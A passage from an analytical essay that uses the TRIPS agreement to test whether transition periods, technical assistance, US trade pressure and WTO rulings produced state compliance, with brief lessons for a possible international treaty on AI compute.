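| Domestic interests | A government enforces a rule for years though strong local groups oppose it and none supports it, or ignores a rule that its strongest industries want | A government holds its laboratories to a limit that they, the chip industry and the military all oppose, with no organized support at home |
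| Unequal bargain | Countries that signed under threat comply in practice as fully as comparable volunteers, and it makes no difference whether rich members keep their promises | States with the worst terms go on complying after the stronger side withholds the benefits it promised |

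## Did extra time and technical help produce compliance?

TRIPS gave poorer members later deadlines and required richer members to help them, which makes it a way to test the management view's prediction about time and outside help.

### The deadlines

TRIPS came into force on 1 January 1995, and every member had a year before it had to apply the agreement. The Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS AGREEMENT 7* reproduces the articles on timing. Article 65 gave developing countries four more years. Countries moving from central planning to a market economy could claim the same delay if they were having trouble reforming their IP systems. Developing countries got another five years for any field, usually medicines or farm chemicals, in which they did not yet grant product patents. Least developed countries (LDCs), the poorest group on a United Nations list, got ten years from 1996, and the Council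 for TRIPS has since extended their exemption three times.

| Members and duties | First deadline | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, all duties | 1 January 1996 | None |
| Developing countries and economies in transition, most duties | 1 January 2000 | None |
| Developing countries, product patents in fields they had not covered | 1 January 2005 | None |
| LDCs, most duties | 1 January 2006 | 1 July 2013, 1 July 2021, 1 July 2034 |
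| LDCs, patents and test data for medicines | 1 January 2006 | 1 January 2016, 1 January 2033 |

From 1996 every member, even an LDC, had to treat foreign right holders at least as well as its own and could not favor one foreign country's right holders over another's. Developing countries could not weaken their laws during their extra time to comply. Those that delayed drug patents still had to accept applications and store them in a "mailbox" until drug patents became available. The United States brought a WTO case against India over this duty.

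Article 66 gives two reasons for the LDC exemption. One is "economic, financial and administrative constraints", which is close to what Chayes and Chayes meant by weak capacity. The other is a "need for flexibility to create a viable technological base", which in practice means letting local firms learn by copying before patents stop them. An LDC that waits until the last day to comply may therefore be using the exemption for its intended purpose.

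The LDCs never got quite what they asked for. In 2005 they wanted fifteen more years, some rich members wanted to give five, and they settled on seven and a half. *After the second extension of the transition period for LDCs* (Hold and Mercurio, 2013) found no reason for that figure beyond bargaining. In return, the LDCs agreed not to roll back the steps they had already taken, as *LDCs Agree To Shorter Extension For TRIPS Implementation* (Gerhardsen, 2005) reported. In 2013 they asked for an exemption that would last as long as they remained LDCs. They got eight years, and the promise not to roll back was weakened to an expression of "determination" to keep making progress. By 2021 they wanted the exemption to continue for twelve years after a country leaves the LDC list. They got thirteen years and nothing for countries that leave, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable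 development.

The council approved the three extensions 33, 20 and 2 days before the exemption would have lapsed. The latest, the WTO's *Extension of the Transition Period under Article 66.1* (2021), is dated 29 June 2021. Together they lengthened the exemption from ten years to thirty-eight and a half. After the first extension, a finance ministry had little reason to pay for patent examiners before the next deadline.

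Hold and Mercurio wondered whether LDCs would ever have to comply. They thought members could instead have let the deadline pass, leaving the LDCs formally in breach, and agreed not to sue them for a set period. They considered this more honest and more likely to keep some pressure on both sides, though they conceded it would not by itself improve compliance.

### Bangladesh leaves the list later than planned

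A country can lose the exemption well before 2034. The draft of the 2021 decision, as quoted by the advocacy group Third World Network, exempts LDCs until that date or until they stop being LDCs. Bangladesh was due to leave the list on 24 November 2026, but on 29 October the UN General Assembly moved the date to 24 November 2029, as bdnews24.com reported in *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). Nepal got the same extension.

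Bangladesh must therefore apply the whole of TRIPS, including patents on medicines, from November 2029. This is three years later than it expected a few months ago, but more than four and a half years earlier than for countries that stay on the list. A further postponement is possible, since the UN had already moved the original date of 2024 because of the pandemic.

Officials have somewhat overstated the leeway a country gets after graduation. In June 2026 a deputy director-general of the WTO told the Bangladeshi state news agency that a country graduating in 2026 would have until 2029 to finish aligning itself with WTO rules (BSS, *WTO sees extended LDC transition period as opportunity for Bangladesh*, 2026). He was referring to a ministerial decision adopted in Abu Dhabi (WTO, 2024). It lets a country keep its access to LDC training and special dispute procedures for three years after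 graduation, but does not postpone any TRIPS duty. Under the dispute procedures, other members should show restraint in bringing cases. On the present schedule, Bangladesh will have to comply from November 2029 and will have some protection from complaints until November 2032, a weak version of the truce that Hold and Mercurio suggested.

The reasons for the delay fit the management view only in part. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) reported that the General Assembly cited economic uncertainty, external shocks and persistent vulnerabilities. But the UN committee that reviews the list had found Bangladesh well above the thresholds on all three of its criteria (income, human resources and economic vulnerability) and at very low risk of falling back. Bangladeshi businesses had asked for more time, partly because graduation could cause problems for the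 clothing and drug industries. Drug makers benefit when their country need not patent medicines, even if it has enough patent examiners to do so. The committee also warned Bangladesh against using the extension to put off reforms.

### How countries used the time

*How compliant are developing countries with their TRIPS obligations?* (Hamdan-Livramento, 2009) provides the most direct measure of what countries did with their transition periods. It scores the laws of 53 developing countries for each year from 1994 to 2007. A country gets up to one point in each of seven categories: copyright, trademarks, geographical indications (such as the names of wine regions), industrial designs, patents, chip layouts and secret information. It earns the point if its law protects the right for at least as long as TRIPS requires. Three categories are divided further, so a country that grants twenty-year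 patents and extends them to medicines, but does not protect new plant varieties, gets two-thirds of a point for patents.

The index counts only what a country's laws say and, as Hamdan-Livramento notes, leaves out enforcement. A country could score the full seven points without ever prosecuting anyone for piracy. The index also can't show whether a government chose to comply. For example, Deere's slides, *The Implementation Game*, list Guyana among the countries that had major TRIPS reforms outstanding in 2000, yet Guyana already met the fifty-year minimum for copyright under a 1956 law that predates its independence by a decade.

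Nearly every country in the index used its transition period. Mexico, Romania, South Africa and Côte d'Ivoire were among the few that finished early. Hamdan-Livramento writes in the abstract that some countries overran their transition periods, but in the analysis that most did, excluding LDCs. Deere's slides give 25 examples of developing countries that had completed most major reforms by the 2000 deadline and 24 that had not. These are only examples, but lateness was evidently common.

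Most developing countries that reached a high score, which Hamdan-Livramento sets at five or more, did so around the 2000 deadline, whatever their income or capacity for innovation. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, and it is evidence against capacity being the main constraint. If each government had been waiting until it could afford lawyers and drafters, the dates should have been more scattered. The method may slightly favor this result, because Hamdan-Livramento assumed from the start that members would use their transition periods, but the dates come from the laws themselves.

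Income was still correlated with the index, however. The correlation was 0.29 across the whole sample, which statistically explains about 9 percent of the variation, and 0.58 among low-income countries, which explains about a third. These figures are hard to interpret because they pool many years in which both incomes and scores tended to rise. In 2000, only four of the 27 high scorers were low-income countries, which made up roughly a quarter of the sample. But about half of the low-income countries were LDCs, which had no duty to comply for another six years. Without the LDCs, the other low-income countries don't look much slower than the rest of the sample.

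Deere's examples fit this pattern. Bolivia, Honduras and Cameroon were on time, while Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which could afford all the consultants they needed, were late.

Hamdan-Livramento also found that countries in regional agreements with IP obligations tended to comply sooner. The groups are varied and include the Andean Community, the North American Free Trade Agreement, the European Communities (which Poland, Romania and Slovakia were preparing to join) and two African IP organizations. A government that wants to join the European Union may rewrite its laws for reasons that have little to do with TRIPS, and countries that accept regional IP obligations may already be readier to comply. Still, these countries had the same transition periods as others at their level of development, so something other than time led them to comply sooner.

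### Laws that nobody required

*Disparities Seen In Developing Countries' TRIPS Implementation* (Saez, 2007) reported from a seminar in Geneva that Deere had sorted 107 developing countries into three groups. One group had gone beyond its TRIPS obligations ("TRIPS-plus"), another made mixed use of the flexibilities, and the third was still working toward the minimum. Deere found no clear correlation between the strength of IP standards and income per head. Among countries with less than $1,000 per head in 2003, her slides place thirteen in the group below the TRIPS minimum and thirteen in the TRIPS-plus group.

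This was lawful for most countries in the lowest group, because they were LDCs whose extra time had not run out. The fourteen LDCs with TRIPS-plus laws are more surprising. They had no duty to meet even the minimum, and some of them, such as Niger and Mali, are among the poorest countries in the world.

But twelve of the fourteen countries belong to the African Intellectual Property Organization, known by its French initials OAPI, which sets common IP rules for its mostly French-speaking members. An Algerian diplomat who coordinated the African Group at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for IP, told the same seminar that regional bodies such as OAPI sometimes made decisions that applied in countries that had never discussed them. The twelve OAPI members are therefore close to a single observation. The other two countries, Cambodia and Nepal, joined the WTO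 after it was founded and had to negotiate terms of entry.

In this case, weak capacity seems to have led states to enact more than the treaty required. Deere told the seminar that most developing countries had little IP expertise outside one small office, had few active interest groups, and deferred to that office. A lawyer from UNCTAD added that countries that had taken part in the TRIPS negotiations used the treaty's flexibilities, while those that had played little part ended up with higher protection. Adopting a strict model law takes much less expertise than writing an exception for compulsory licences, which requires someone who knows that the treaty permits it.

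A poor state can therefore have an impressive statute, particularly if a regional office writes it, but may lack courts and police that can apply it. Sources on LDCs seem to contradict one another, probably because progress can mean either passing laws or having institutions that work. Deere lists twelve LDCs that had made major legislative changes well before their deadline, whereas Hold and Mercurio say that the vast majority of LDCs had made no substantial progress by 2013. The United States argued that year that many LDCs already had IP laws and enforcement mechanisms.

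### Help on request

Article 67 obliges developed countries to provide technical and financial cooperation "on request and on mutually agreed terms and conditions". This covers help with drafting laws, preventing the abuse of IP rights, setting up or strengthening offices and agencies, and training staff. Hold and Mercurio point out that it is unclear what the duty requires. A developed country might fulfil it by spending a certain sum, or might still be in breach until the recipient has implemented TRIPS. No one had brought a dispute over it.

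Deere's slides chart spending on IP capacity-building from 1995 to 2006 by six bodies: WIPO, the WTO, the European Commission, the European Patent Office, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the US patent office. Japan worked mainly through WIPO. According to Hold and Mercurio, donors generally assumed that help should lead to better protection for their own companies abroad, so most of it went to emerging economies whose markets mattered to those companies. Canada had no specialized program, and Australia concentrated on the Pacific. Little help went to the poorest countries, which needed it most according to the management view.

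Critics also charge that donors led recipients to adopt the donors' own preferences. Deere reported that the largest donors, such as WIPO, strongly influenced the national IP offices they funded. The Algerian diplomat said in December 2007 that WIPO had begun to mention TRIPS flexibilities in its assistance only in the previous two years. By then the 2000 deadline was long past, and many countries had rewritten their laws without that advice. The UNCTAD lawyer spoke of a "race" among providers of assistance to win countries over.

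These speakers had positions to defend, and a government may have good reasons to want strong IP law. The UNCTAD lawyer himself described West African producers who were keen on drug patents, which they expected to attract foreign investment, though he thought they underrated the alternatives. But Article 67 includes help in preventing the abuse of IP rights, so assistance that left out the flexibilities would have been incomplete under the treaty's terms.

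When members granted the first LDC extension in 2005, they also asked each LDC to submit an assessment of its priority needs, preferably by January 2008, so that donors could respond. By July 2013, eight of the 34 LDC members had done so.

The eight submissions varied widely. Uganda and Sierra Leone had British funding and outside consultants, and Uganda produced a full program with a timetable and a budget of $2 million. Bangladesh wrote its own twenty-page paper and asked for about $71 million, a fifth of it for community museums and research on traditional knowledge. Some donors thought aid under Article 67 should pay only for TRIPS compliance, and there was no agreed procedure for handling applications. Hold and Mercurio concluded that none of the eight countries had received substantial extra help as a result of filing an assessment.

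LDCs then said they would have implemented TRIPS if they had received the money, while rich countries said they would provide money if LDCs treated implementation as a priority. Hold and Mercurio add that many people in the development agencies that controlled the budgets doubted whether stronger IP protection was good for LDCs. Members' 2013 decision to extend the deadline again did not mention the assessments.

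This partly supports the management view. Countries did lack capacity, and those that never received help are not evidence that help fails. But Chayes and Chayes expected treaty partners to work on such problems together, whereas under TRIPS both sides lost interest whenever the deadline was far away.

### Whether help changed enforcement

Evidence on results is thin. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Intellectual Property* (2004) that American efforts had contributed to stronger laws overseas but that challenges remained. Its testimony the following June was blunter, saying that enforcement was still weak in many countries, according to the highlights in beSpacific's *Enforcement of U.S. Intellectual Property Rights Abroad Remains Weak*. The auditors cited organized crime, economic factors and the effect of other governments'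 policy goals on their "political will". In some regions, American security interests also took precedence over IP.

Sell had found the same pattern before TRIPS took effect. We can't tell from this what training achieved, because American efforts abroad included trade threats as well as seminars. A country might have passed a law because of the threats and then neglected it because the seminars were useless, or it might have enforced the law even less without the seminars.

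An outside review examined WIPO's assistance from 2008 to 2010. According to Third World Network's summary, the review found that WIPO lacked a clear understanding of its activities' purpose in development, and that there was too little transparency, monitoring and evaluation. If WIPO did not follow up on its projects, it had no good way of knowing whether the officials it trained did anything differently afterward. The review is not fully independent of the other evidence, however. Intellectual Property Watch's *Debate at WIPO over process for technical assistance review* (2011) names the reviewers as the economist Santiago Roca and Carolyn Deere-Birkbeck, who had already argued, under the name Deere, that WIPO influenced national IP offices. An evaluator without that history might have been less critical, although the lack of monitoring is a fairly factual complaint.

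To help projects succeed, USAID's *Intellectual Property and Developing Countries* advises donors to focus on local needs and interests, build local support, strengthen local institutions and plan for sustainability. The first two points concern whether anyone in the country wants the project, which suggests that in practice donors could not treat capacity and willingness as separate problems.

### Telling incapacity from unwillingness

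Extra time seems to have worked best for passing laws, when governments believed the deadline was real. Many developing countries rewrote their statutes around the date when most of their obligations took effect. That date was fixed, with no general extension, and many of these countries had a trading partner ready to complain. LDCs had a deadline that could be extended and faced almost no risk of a complaint, because their markets were too small to be worth a case and suing them would have looked terrible. They also had far fewer resources, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the deadline. There is not enough evidence to say that either time or technical help made much difference to courts and police.

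Better evidence would come from comparing duties that require different amounts of staff and expertise. Lengthening a copyright term takes one sentence in a statute, while examining drug patents takes chemists. If a government amends the statute promptly but has a ten-year backlog of patent applications, the problem is probably just a shortage of chemists. If it has neither lengthened the term nor started examining patents years after its deadline, that shortage is probably not the only reason.

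The failure of 26 LDCs to submit a needs assessment is weak evidence of indifference. Preparing one took staff and money, the very shortages the assessments were supposed to address, and the early applicants had gained little from doing so.

The most useful evidence would come from what happens after help arrives. Suppose a donor pays for training and equipment for customs officers at half of a country's ports, chosen at random, and starts at the other half two years later. If seizures and prosecutions rise at the first group of ports and stay higher after the donor leaves, lack of capacity was a constraint. If officers attend the courses and nothing changes, the donor should look at their orders and incentives. Someone would also have to survey what shops are selling, because seizures can rise simply when more counterfeits arrive.

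An AI treaty with wide membership would face the same question about states that have data centers but few people able to inspect them. A single fixed grace period looks more promising than an exemption that members can renew as a group, provided that help is tied to steps outsiders can check, such as setting up a working register of large chip clusters. Long delays would also be riskier than under TRIPS. Rich countries could tolerate the LDC exemption because sales of copied medicines in Niger cost them very little. Under an AI treaty, a country with cheap electricity and a thirteen-year exemption from a compute limit could host a training run that the other members had agreed to ban.

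## Did trade pressure produce compliance?

Many of the countries that rewrote their laws around the 2000 deadline had a trading partner ready to punish them if they didn't. If the enforcement view is right, that threat should have mattered more than extra time or training. The United States has threatened more countries over IP than anyone else has, usually without a WTO ruling, so testing this view mostly means examining the effects of American policy.

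### How the United States applies pressure

Each spring the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes a review called Special 301, which Congress created in 1988. It lists countries that USTR believes protect IP poorly or shut out Americans who depend on it (China IP Law Update, *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR’s 2026 Special 301 Report*, 2026). The list's two lower levels, the Watch List and the Priority Watch List, carry no automatic penalty. If USTR names a country a "Priority Foreign Country", it must decide within 30 days whether to open a case that can end in tariffs.

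In its latest review of more than 100 trading partners, USTR (2026) put 19 on the Watch List and six, including China and India, on the Priority Watch List, and made Vietnam the only Priority Foreign Country. The total of 26 is fewer than half of the 59 countries it criticized in 2000, but USTR decides for itself whom to list, so the drop doesn't show that compliance improved.

An investigation can follow under Section 301, the law that the United States used against Brazil in the 1980s. A company can petition for one, or USTR can start one itself. USTR requests consultations with the foreign government and decides whether its conduct is "actionable". If so, it can respond with tariffs, import restrictions, or fees and limits on services. The process takes 135 to 470 days from petition to action, according to American Action Forum's *The New Section 301 Tariff Regime*.

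Under the same rough assumptions as before (d = 0.9 and a permanent penalty), the WTO's 29-month timetable would deter breaches worth up to about 3.4 times the yearly loss from the penalty. The slowest Section 301 case would deter breaches worth up to about 7 times that loss, and the fastest up to about 25 times. Section 301 should therefore be the better deterrent, as long as the target expects to be penalized if it cheats and not if it complies.

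WTO members have promised to take complaints about TRIPS to the WTO, however, so since 1995 the United States has not been able to lawfully raise tariffs on a fellow member over a TRIPS breach without a ruling. It could still withdraw trade preferences granted under its Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), which let developing countries export many goods to the United States duty-free. American law made IP protection one of the criteria for eligibility. A country that loses its preferences faces the ordinary tariff, which is often only a few percent. The program lapsed at the end of 2020 and Congress did not renew it for years, which weakened the threat of withdrawal.

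Trade agreements are the other main tool. A partner accepts TRIPS-plus rules and gets better access to the American market in return.

### Argentina and Ukraine lose their preferences

In January 1997 the United States announced that it would withdraw half of Argentina's tariff preferences, covering about $260 million of exports a year, because of weak patent protection for medicines. If the ordinary duty on those goods averaged 5 percent, the penalty was about $13 million a year. Argentina's drug market was worth several billion dollars, and local companies that sold copies had a large share of it. Argentina kept to its own schedule and began granting drug patents in October 2000. Years later the United States was still complaining about Argentina's rules on drug companies' test data.

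The enforcement view predicts this outcome when the penalty is small and the temptation is large. But Argentina's delay on drug patents did not breach TRIPS, because its transition period for them ran until January 2005, so the United States was punishing it for using time the agreement allowed.

Argentina spent most of the following decades on the Priority Watch List. In 2026 USTR moved it down a level after it promised stronger protection and enforcement in a trade agreement with the United States, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Special 301 Report*. The report is a summary from a business lobby that campaigns for such protection. So far, USTR has rewarded only Argentina's promise.

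Ukraine's offense was easier to see because its factories pressed pirated CDs for export. The US Trade Representative named Ukraine a Priority Foreign Country in March 2001 and withdrew its trade preferences that August. In January 2002, the United States imposed 100 percent tariffs on $75 million of Ukrainian goods. Ukraine's parliament passed a law on licensing disc plants the same month, but the United States considered it too weak. Parliament passed a stronger law in July 2005. The United States lifted the tariffs that August and restored the preferences in January 2006.

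This is probably the best case for preference withdrawal, though it took more than four years and the tariffs may have had more effect. Ukraine also had new leaders from early 2005, who wanted to join the WTO and needed American agreement to do so. Ukraine became a member only in 2008, so TRIPS did not bind it during the dispute. Better control of its factories may not have reduced piracy worldwide, since disc presses can be moved to another country.

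In 2013 USTR named Ukraine a Priority Foreign Country again, this time over online piracy, unlicensed software in government offices and the system for collecting royalties. Ukraine had satisfied the earlier demand about disc plants without solving these other problems.

### Pressure over medicines

In 1988 the United States imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $39 million of Brazilian goods. It lifted them in 1990, but Brazil's congress did not pass the promised law until May 1996. The law allowed drug patents from 1997, more than seven years before TRIPS required them. Pressure probably contributed, but Brazil's government also wanted foreign investment, and the six-year gap between the end of the tariffs and the law makes their influence less certain.

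In 2001 Brazil's health ministry got lower prices for AIDS drugs by threatening to issue compulsory licences, and that June the United States dropped a WTO complaint about part of Brazil's patent law. In May 2007 Brazil issued a compulsory licence for efavirenz, an AIDS drug that Merck was selling to it for $1.59 a dose. Merck had offered a 30 percent discount, but an Indian copy cost about 45 cents. The United States did not respond with tariffs. TRIPS permits compulsory licences, so if American pressure had stopped Brazil from issuing one, compliance would not have improved.

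Trade pressure failed more clearly in South Africa. The United States withheld some trade preferences in 1998 over a South African law meant to make medicines cheaper. AIDS activists then disrupted Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign, and the administration backed down in 1999. The protests were more effective than any South African retaliation against American exports could have been. In May 2000 President Clinton ordered officials not to press African countries over AIDS drug policies that complied with TRIPS.

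USTR again targeted Brazil in July 2025, when it opened a Section 301 case covering IP, ethanol, electronic payments, deforestation and other subjects. In November 2026 it invited comments on changes to the resulting action (USTR 2026). If Brazil's copyright enforcement improves now, it will be hard to tell which complaint was responsible.

### Buying stronger protection

Since 2000 the United States has signed trade agreements containing IP chapters with Jordan, Chile, Singapore, Peru, South Korea and others. These typically require longer copyright terms and patent extensions to make up for regulatory delays. Many also require data exclusivity, a period during which regulators may not rely on one company's drug trials to approve another company's copy. A country that gives such protection to American owners must extend it to owners from every WTO member, because TRIPS has no general exception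 for new trade agreements.

The United States has the most influence between the signing of a trade agreement and its entry into force, when it can delay the agreement until it is satisfied with the partner's laws. Guatemala's congress repealed its data exclusivity rule in late 2004, while a Central American trade agreement awaited approval in Washington. The United States objected, and the congress restored protection in March 2005.

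This fits Hamdan-Livramento's finding, also about laws, that countries in regional agreements with IP obligations met TRIPS standards sooner. Once an agreement is in force, the United States has to rely on the agreement's dispute procedures, which it has hardly used over IP. A government that passes the required statute and then neglects it is therefore fairly safe from a US challenge.

### Three agreements with China, and then a fourth

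The United States has put more pressure on China over IP than on any other country. China joined the WTO in December 2001, so it had no TRIPS obligations during the disputes of the 1990s. Those disputes still show what a credible tariff threat can change.

| Agreement | American pressure | Changes in law and policy | Changes in copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1992 | Threatened tariffs on a list of about $1.5 billion of goods | Patents on medicines, Berne Convention membership, a law on trade secrets | Little sign of a fall; factories making pirated CDs multiplied |
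| February 1995 | Announced 100 percent tariffs on $1.08 billion of goods | Enforcement task forces, a six-month campaign, inspections of disc plants | Raids and seizures rose, but many plants kept producing |
| June 1996 | Threatened tariffs on about $2 billion of goods | Closure of 15 disc plants, tighter controls on the rest | Exports of pirated discs fell sharply; software copying barely changed |
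| January 2020 | Imposed tariffs on about $370 billion of goods | Stronger patent, copyright and trade secret laws | Disputed, with no good independent measure |

In the 1990s China settled each time before the threatened tariffs took effect. It changed its statutes quickly in 1992 but had to make a second agreement about enforcing them and a third about enforcing the second. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, estimated that 96 percent of the software in use in China was unlicensed in 1996, 82 percent in 2006 and 66 percent in 2017. The group changed its methods over that period and has an interest in high numbers, but even its figures show a slow decline, most of which came long after the tariff threats.

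The disc plants were an exception, probably because they were large and few and needed official permission to operate. American investigators could find them and Chinese officials could close them, which nobody could do with millions of office computers. The rule that oil tankers carry separate ballast tanks worked for a similar reason. In this respect, a large AI data center is more like a disc plant than an office computer, though the software it runs is not.

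### The tariffs of 2018

The next confrontation was more about technology than discs. In March 2018 USTR concluded that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology, stole trade secrets through hacking, discriminated in licensing and paid for strategic acquisitions of American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) notes that the United States had won several WTO cases against China by then, but some experts thought the problem was too widespread for the WTO to solve case by case. Some of the practices also fell in gray areas of WTO law or outside it.

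The United States put 25 percent tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods in July 2018 and on another $16 billion in August. China retaliated, and the United States then added tariffs on $200 billion more, at 10 percent at first and 25 percent from May 2019. A further round began that September at 15 percent. According to USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), the United States imposed the tariffs on the first $50 billion in response to the findings on IP and technology, and justified the later increases mainly by China's retaliation and the lack of progress in talks. So about $320 billion of the $370 billion in Chinese goods covered was added after the dispute had become partly about tariffs. China's tariffs covered $110 billion of American trade.

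The United States and China signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020. Under the agreement, if the owner of a trade secret shows that someone had access to it and used materially the same information, the accused must prove innocence. China also promised to extend drug patents after unreasonable delays and not to force technology transfer, a practice it had always denied. It agreed to increase its purchases of American goods and services by at least $200 billion over two years, relative to 2017 levels. The United States halved its most recent round of tariffs to 7.5 percent and kept its earlier tariffs in place.

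Between 2019 and 2021, China revised its laws to strengthen protection for trade secrets, raise damages for infringement and create patent extensions for medicines. Some of these changes began before the agreement, and Chinese companies with patents wanted some of them too. The tariffs may have sped up the changes, but nobody knows by how much.

The Congressional Research Service estimated that China met about 57 percent of its purchase commitment for goods and services. USTR put the shortfall at more than $217 billion out of $535 billion in total purchases. The pandemic and China's efforts to buy farm goods and energy from other countries both contributed to the shortfall.

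Phase One's dispute procedure was much quicker than the WTO's. If 90 days of talks didn't resolve a complaint, either side could take proportionate action without waiting for a ruling. By early 2022, trade statistics clearly showed that China had not made the purchases it had promised. The short deadline did not help much, because USTR took nearly four more years to open a formal Section 301 investigation, on 24 October 2025.

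### The review of whether China kept its promises

In its notice opening the investigation, USTR alleges that China failed to carry out its commitments on IP, forced technology transfer, agriculture and financial services. USTR gives figures for the purchases but none for IP or technology, and asks the public for concrete examples. In February 2026 China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and told Washington to "not shift blame", as Wang (2026) reported in *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*, in the state-owned *China Daily*. The Congressional Research Service gave no outcome for the investigation in May 2026, and USTR does not seem to have announced one by early December.

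Six days after the investigation opened, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that day that the investigation would continue, according to *US Pushes Ahead With China Trade Probe Despite Truce* in Transport Topics. The article added that the case could give Trump leverage in later talks. But in November, following the deal, USTR (2025) suspended a separate Section 301 action against Chinese shipping for a year.

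The truce capped American tariffs at about 20 percent, and China agreed to buy soybeans and suspend new limits on exports of rare earths, minerals that electronics and weapons makers need. When Greer pressed China in November 2026 to honor "past commitments", he singled out farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, according to Times of Oman's *US asks China to uphold Busan trade deal commitments* (2026). IP was not among them. The truce runs until 10 January 2027. On 20 November, Greer said that China would have to ship more rare earths, and faster, before Washington considered extending it, according to EconoTimes's *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026).

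### When the target can hit back

A government will carry out a tariff threat if the chance that the target gives in, multiplied by the value of the concession, exceeds what the tariffs would cost its own economy. Tariffs on Argentina would have cost the United States close to nothing, but tariffs on China mean lost farm exports and possibly a shortage of minerals for American factories. Threats against China are larger, but these costs make them harder to believe, or at least harder to keep up.

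China also threatened counter-tariffs in 1995 and 1996, but it settled. At the time, it depended heavily on American buyers and wanted to join the WTO. In 2018 it retaliated, and in 2025 its control of rare earths gave it something to bargain with. In March 2026 it also opened two investigations into American trade practices, which it has extended to 27 December (AsiaOne, *China extends two trade barrier probes into US till December 27*, 2026). But when Washington announced new Section 301 tariffs in July 2026, Beijing condemned them and held off on retaliating (Xu, *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*, 2026).

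My reading is tentative because it rests on a single country, but I think it would be wrong to call linkage useless against a strong target.

 

The tariffs produced written promises and probably some better laws. But retaliation brought soybeans and minerals into the negotiations, and negotiators had less attention for the original complaint. A promise about AI that depended on the threat of tariffs could lose priority in the same way.

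Tariffs also gain supporters who don't care about the original offense. In October 2026 USTR kept the first $50 billion of tariffs after American businesses asked it to, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*. Even a high tariff gives a target no reason to comply if the target expects to pay it regardless.

Better IP enforcement might not spare Vietnam from US tariffs. The US Trade Representative began investigating Vietnam's IP enforcement in May 2026 and has extended the deadline to 28 February 2027, as The Nation Thailand reported in *US extends Vietnam intellectual property inquiry to February 2027* (2026). Vietnam already pays a 12.5 percent tariff over goods made with forced labor, and faces another investigation over excess production capacity. American makers of steel, seafood, plywood and solar panels have asked for new duties, and would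 presumably still want them if Vietnam eliminated counterfeiting. In late November the United States proposed additional tariffs of up to 35 percent, which could fall to 20 percent if the countries reach a trade agreement, according to VietNamNet's *US proposes additional tariffs of up to 35% on Vietnamese goods* (2026). An agreement would therefore remove at most 15 percentage points, and IP is only one of the subjects in dispute.

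### What the average treaty does

Case studies can mislead, so it helps to know how treaties perform on average. Hoffman and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of the question in *PNAS* in 2022. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies, of which about 82 reported enough detail to combine, as a co-author explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The analysis covered 53 treaties on trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime issues and security.

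Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports the view that enforcement improves compliance, but trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. This may be because a country can often respond to a broken trade promise by closing its own market, even if the treaty doesn't provide for it.

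We can learn little about TRIPS from these results. Researchers usually judge a trade treaty by whether trade grows, and the WTO does well on that measure. *Does WTO Promote Trade?* combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds a positive average effect. But a country's imports can grow even if it doesn't enforce copyright. Hoffman and colleagues also had to put very different outcomes on one statistical scale, and a finding of no measurable effect may reflect poor data as well as an ineffective treaty.

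Governments also choose which treaties to join, which is the problem Downs and colleagues raised about easy promises. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that this selection occurs but argue that a treaty can both attract states that would comply anyway and constrain them afterward. The two effects are difficult to separate, and common statistical methods tend to find that a treaty has an effect even in simulations where it has none.

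### Pressure goes to the hardest cases

Trade pressure has its own selection problem, which tends to make it look less effective than it is. Suppose 80 countries find reform easy, and 60 of them reform without pressure. Another 20 find it hard, and only two of them would reform without pressure. The United States threatens all 20, and six reform, three times as many as would have otherwise. But a researcher who compares the two groups sees reform in 30 percent of the threatened countries and 75 percent of the others, and may conclude that threats backfire.

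Counting only the sanctions that the United States imposed understates the effect of trade pressure, because it leaves out threats that worked. Such a count would include Argentina and Ukraine, which lost their trade preferences after warnings failed, but not China's settlements of the 1990s. Crediting USTR with every reform that follows its threats can also overstate the effect, if it picks countries that are about to reform anyway.

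A fairer test would use a change in pressure unrelated to the target country's conduct. The lapses in GSP are promising because they resulted from disagreements within Congress. When the program lapsed at the end of 2020, countries that had relied heavily on its preferences lost more of their reason to please USTR than countries that had barely used them. If enforcement then weakened more in the first group, the threat of losing preferences had probably contributed to compliance. The effect might take time to appear, because Congress had refunded duties after earlier lapses and exporters may have expected it to do so again.

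Researchers would need to measure infringement directly, for example by sending buyers to the same kinds of shops and websites every year and testing what they buy. Raid counts are unreliable because a government can stage raids for a visiting trade delegation. Testing whether retaliation weakens a threat is even harder. Researchers would need to compare several countries that had similar IP problems and faced the same demand but differed in how much they could hurt the United States, and China has few close equivalents.

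## Did dispute rulings change what states did?

When the United States threatens tariffs, it decides for itself whether the other country has done wrong. In a WTO dispute, a panel decides. If it finds a violation, it must name the article the country broke, and the country then gets a deadline to comply. By late 2026, members had filed more than 640 complaints, fewer than fifty of them about TRIPS. The six below lean toward harder disputes, because governments tend to settle the easier ones before a ruling.

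| Dispute and WTO number | Complaint | Final ruling | Change in law or policy | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, drug patent applications (DS50) | US, July 1996 | January 1998, after 18 months | Statute of March 1999 | Applicants gained secure filing dates |
| China, IP enforcement (DS362) | US, April 2007 | March 2009, after 23 months | Copyright and customs rules amended by March 2010 | Little that anyone can trace to the ruling |
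| United States, music in bars and shops (DS160) | EU, January 1999 | July 2000, after 18 months | None | None, apart from three years of payments |
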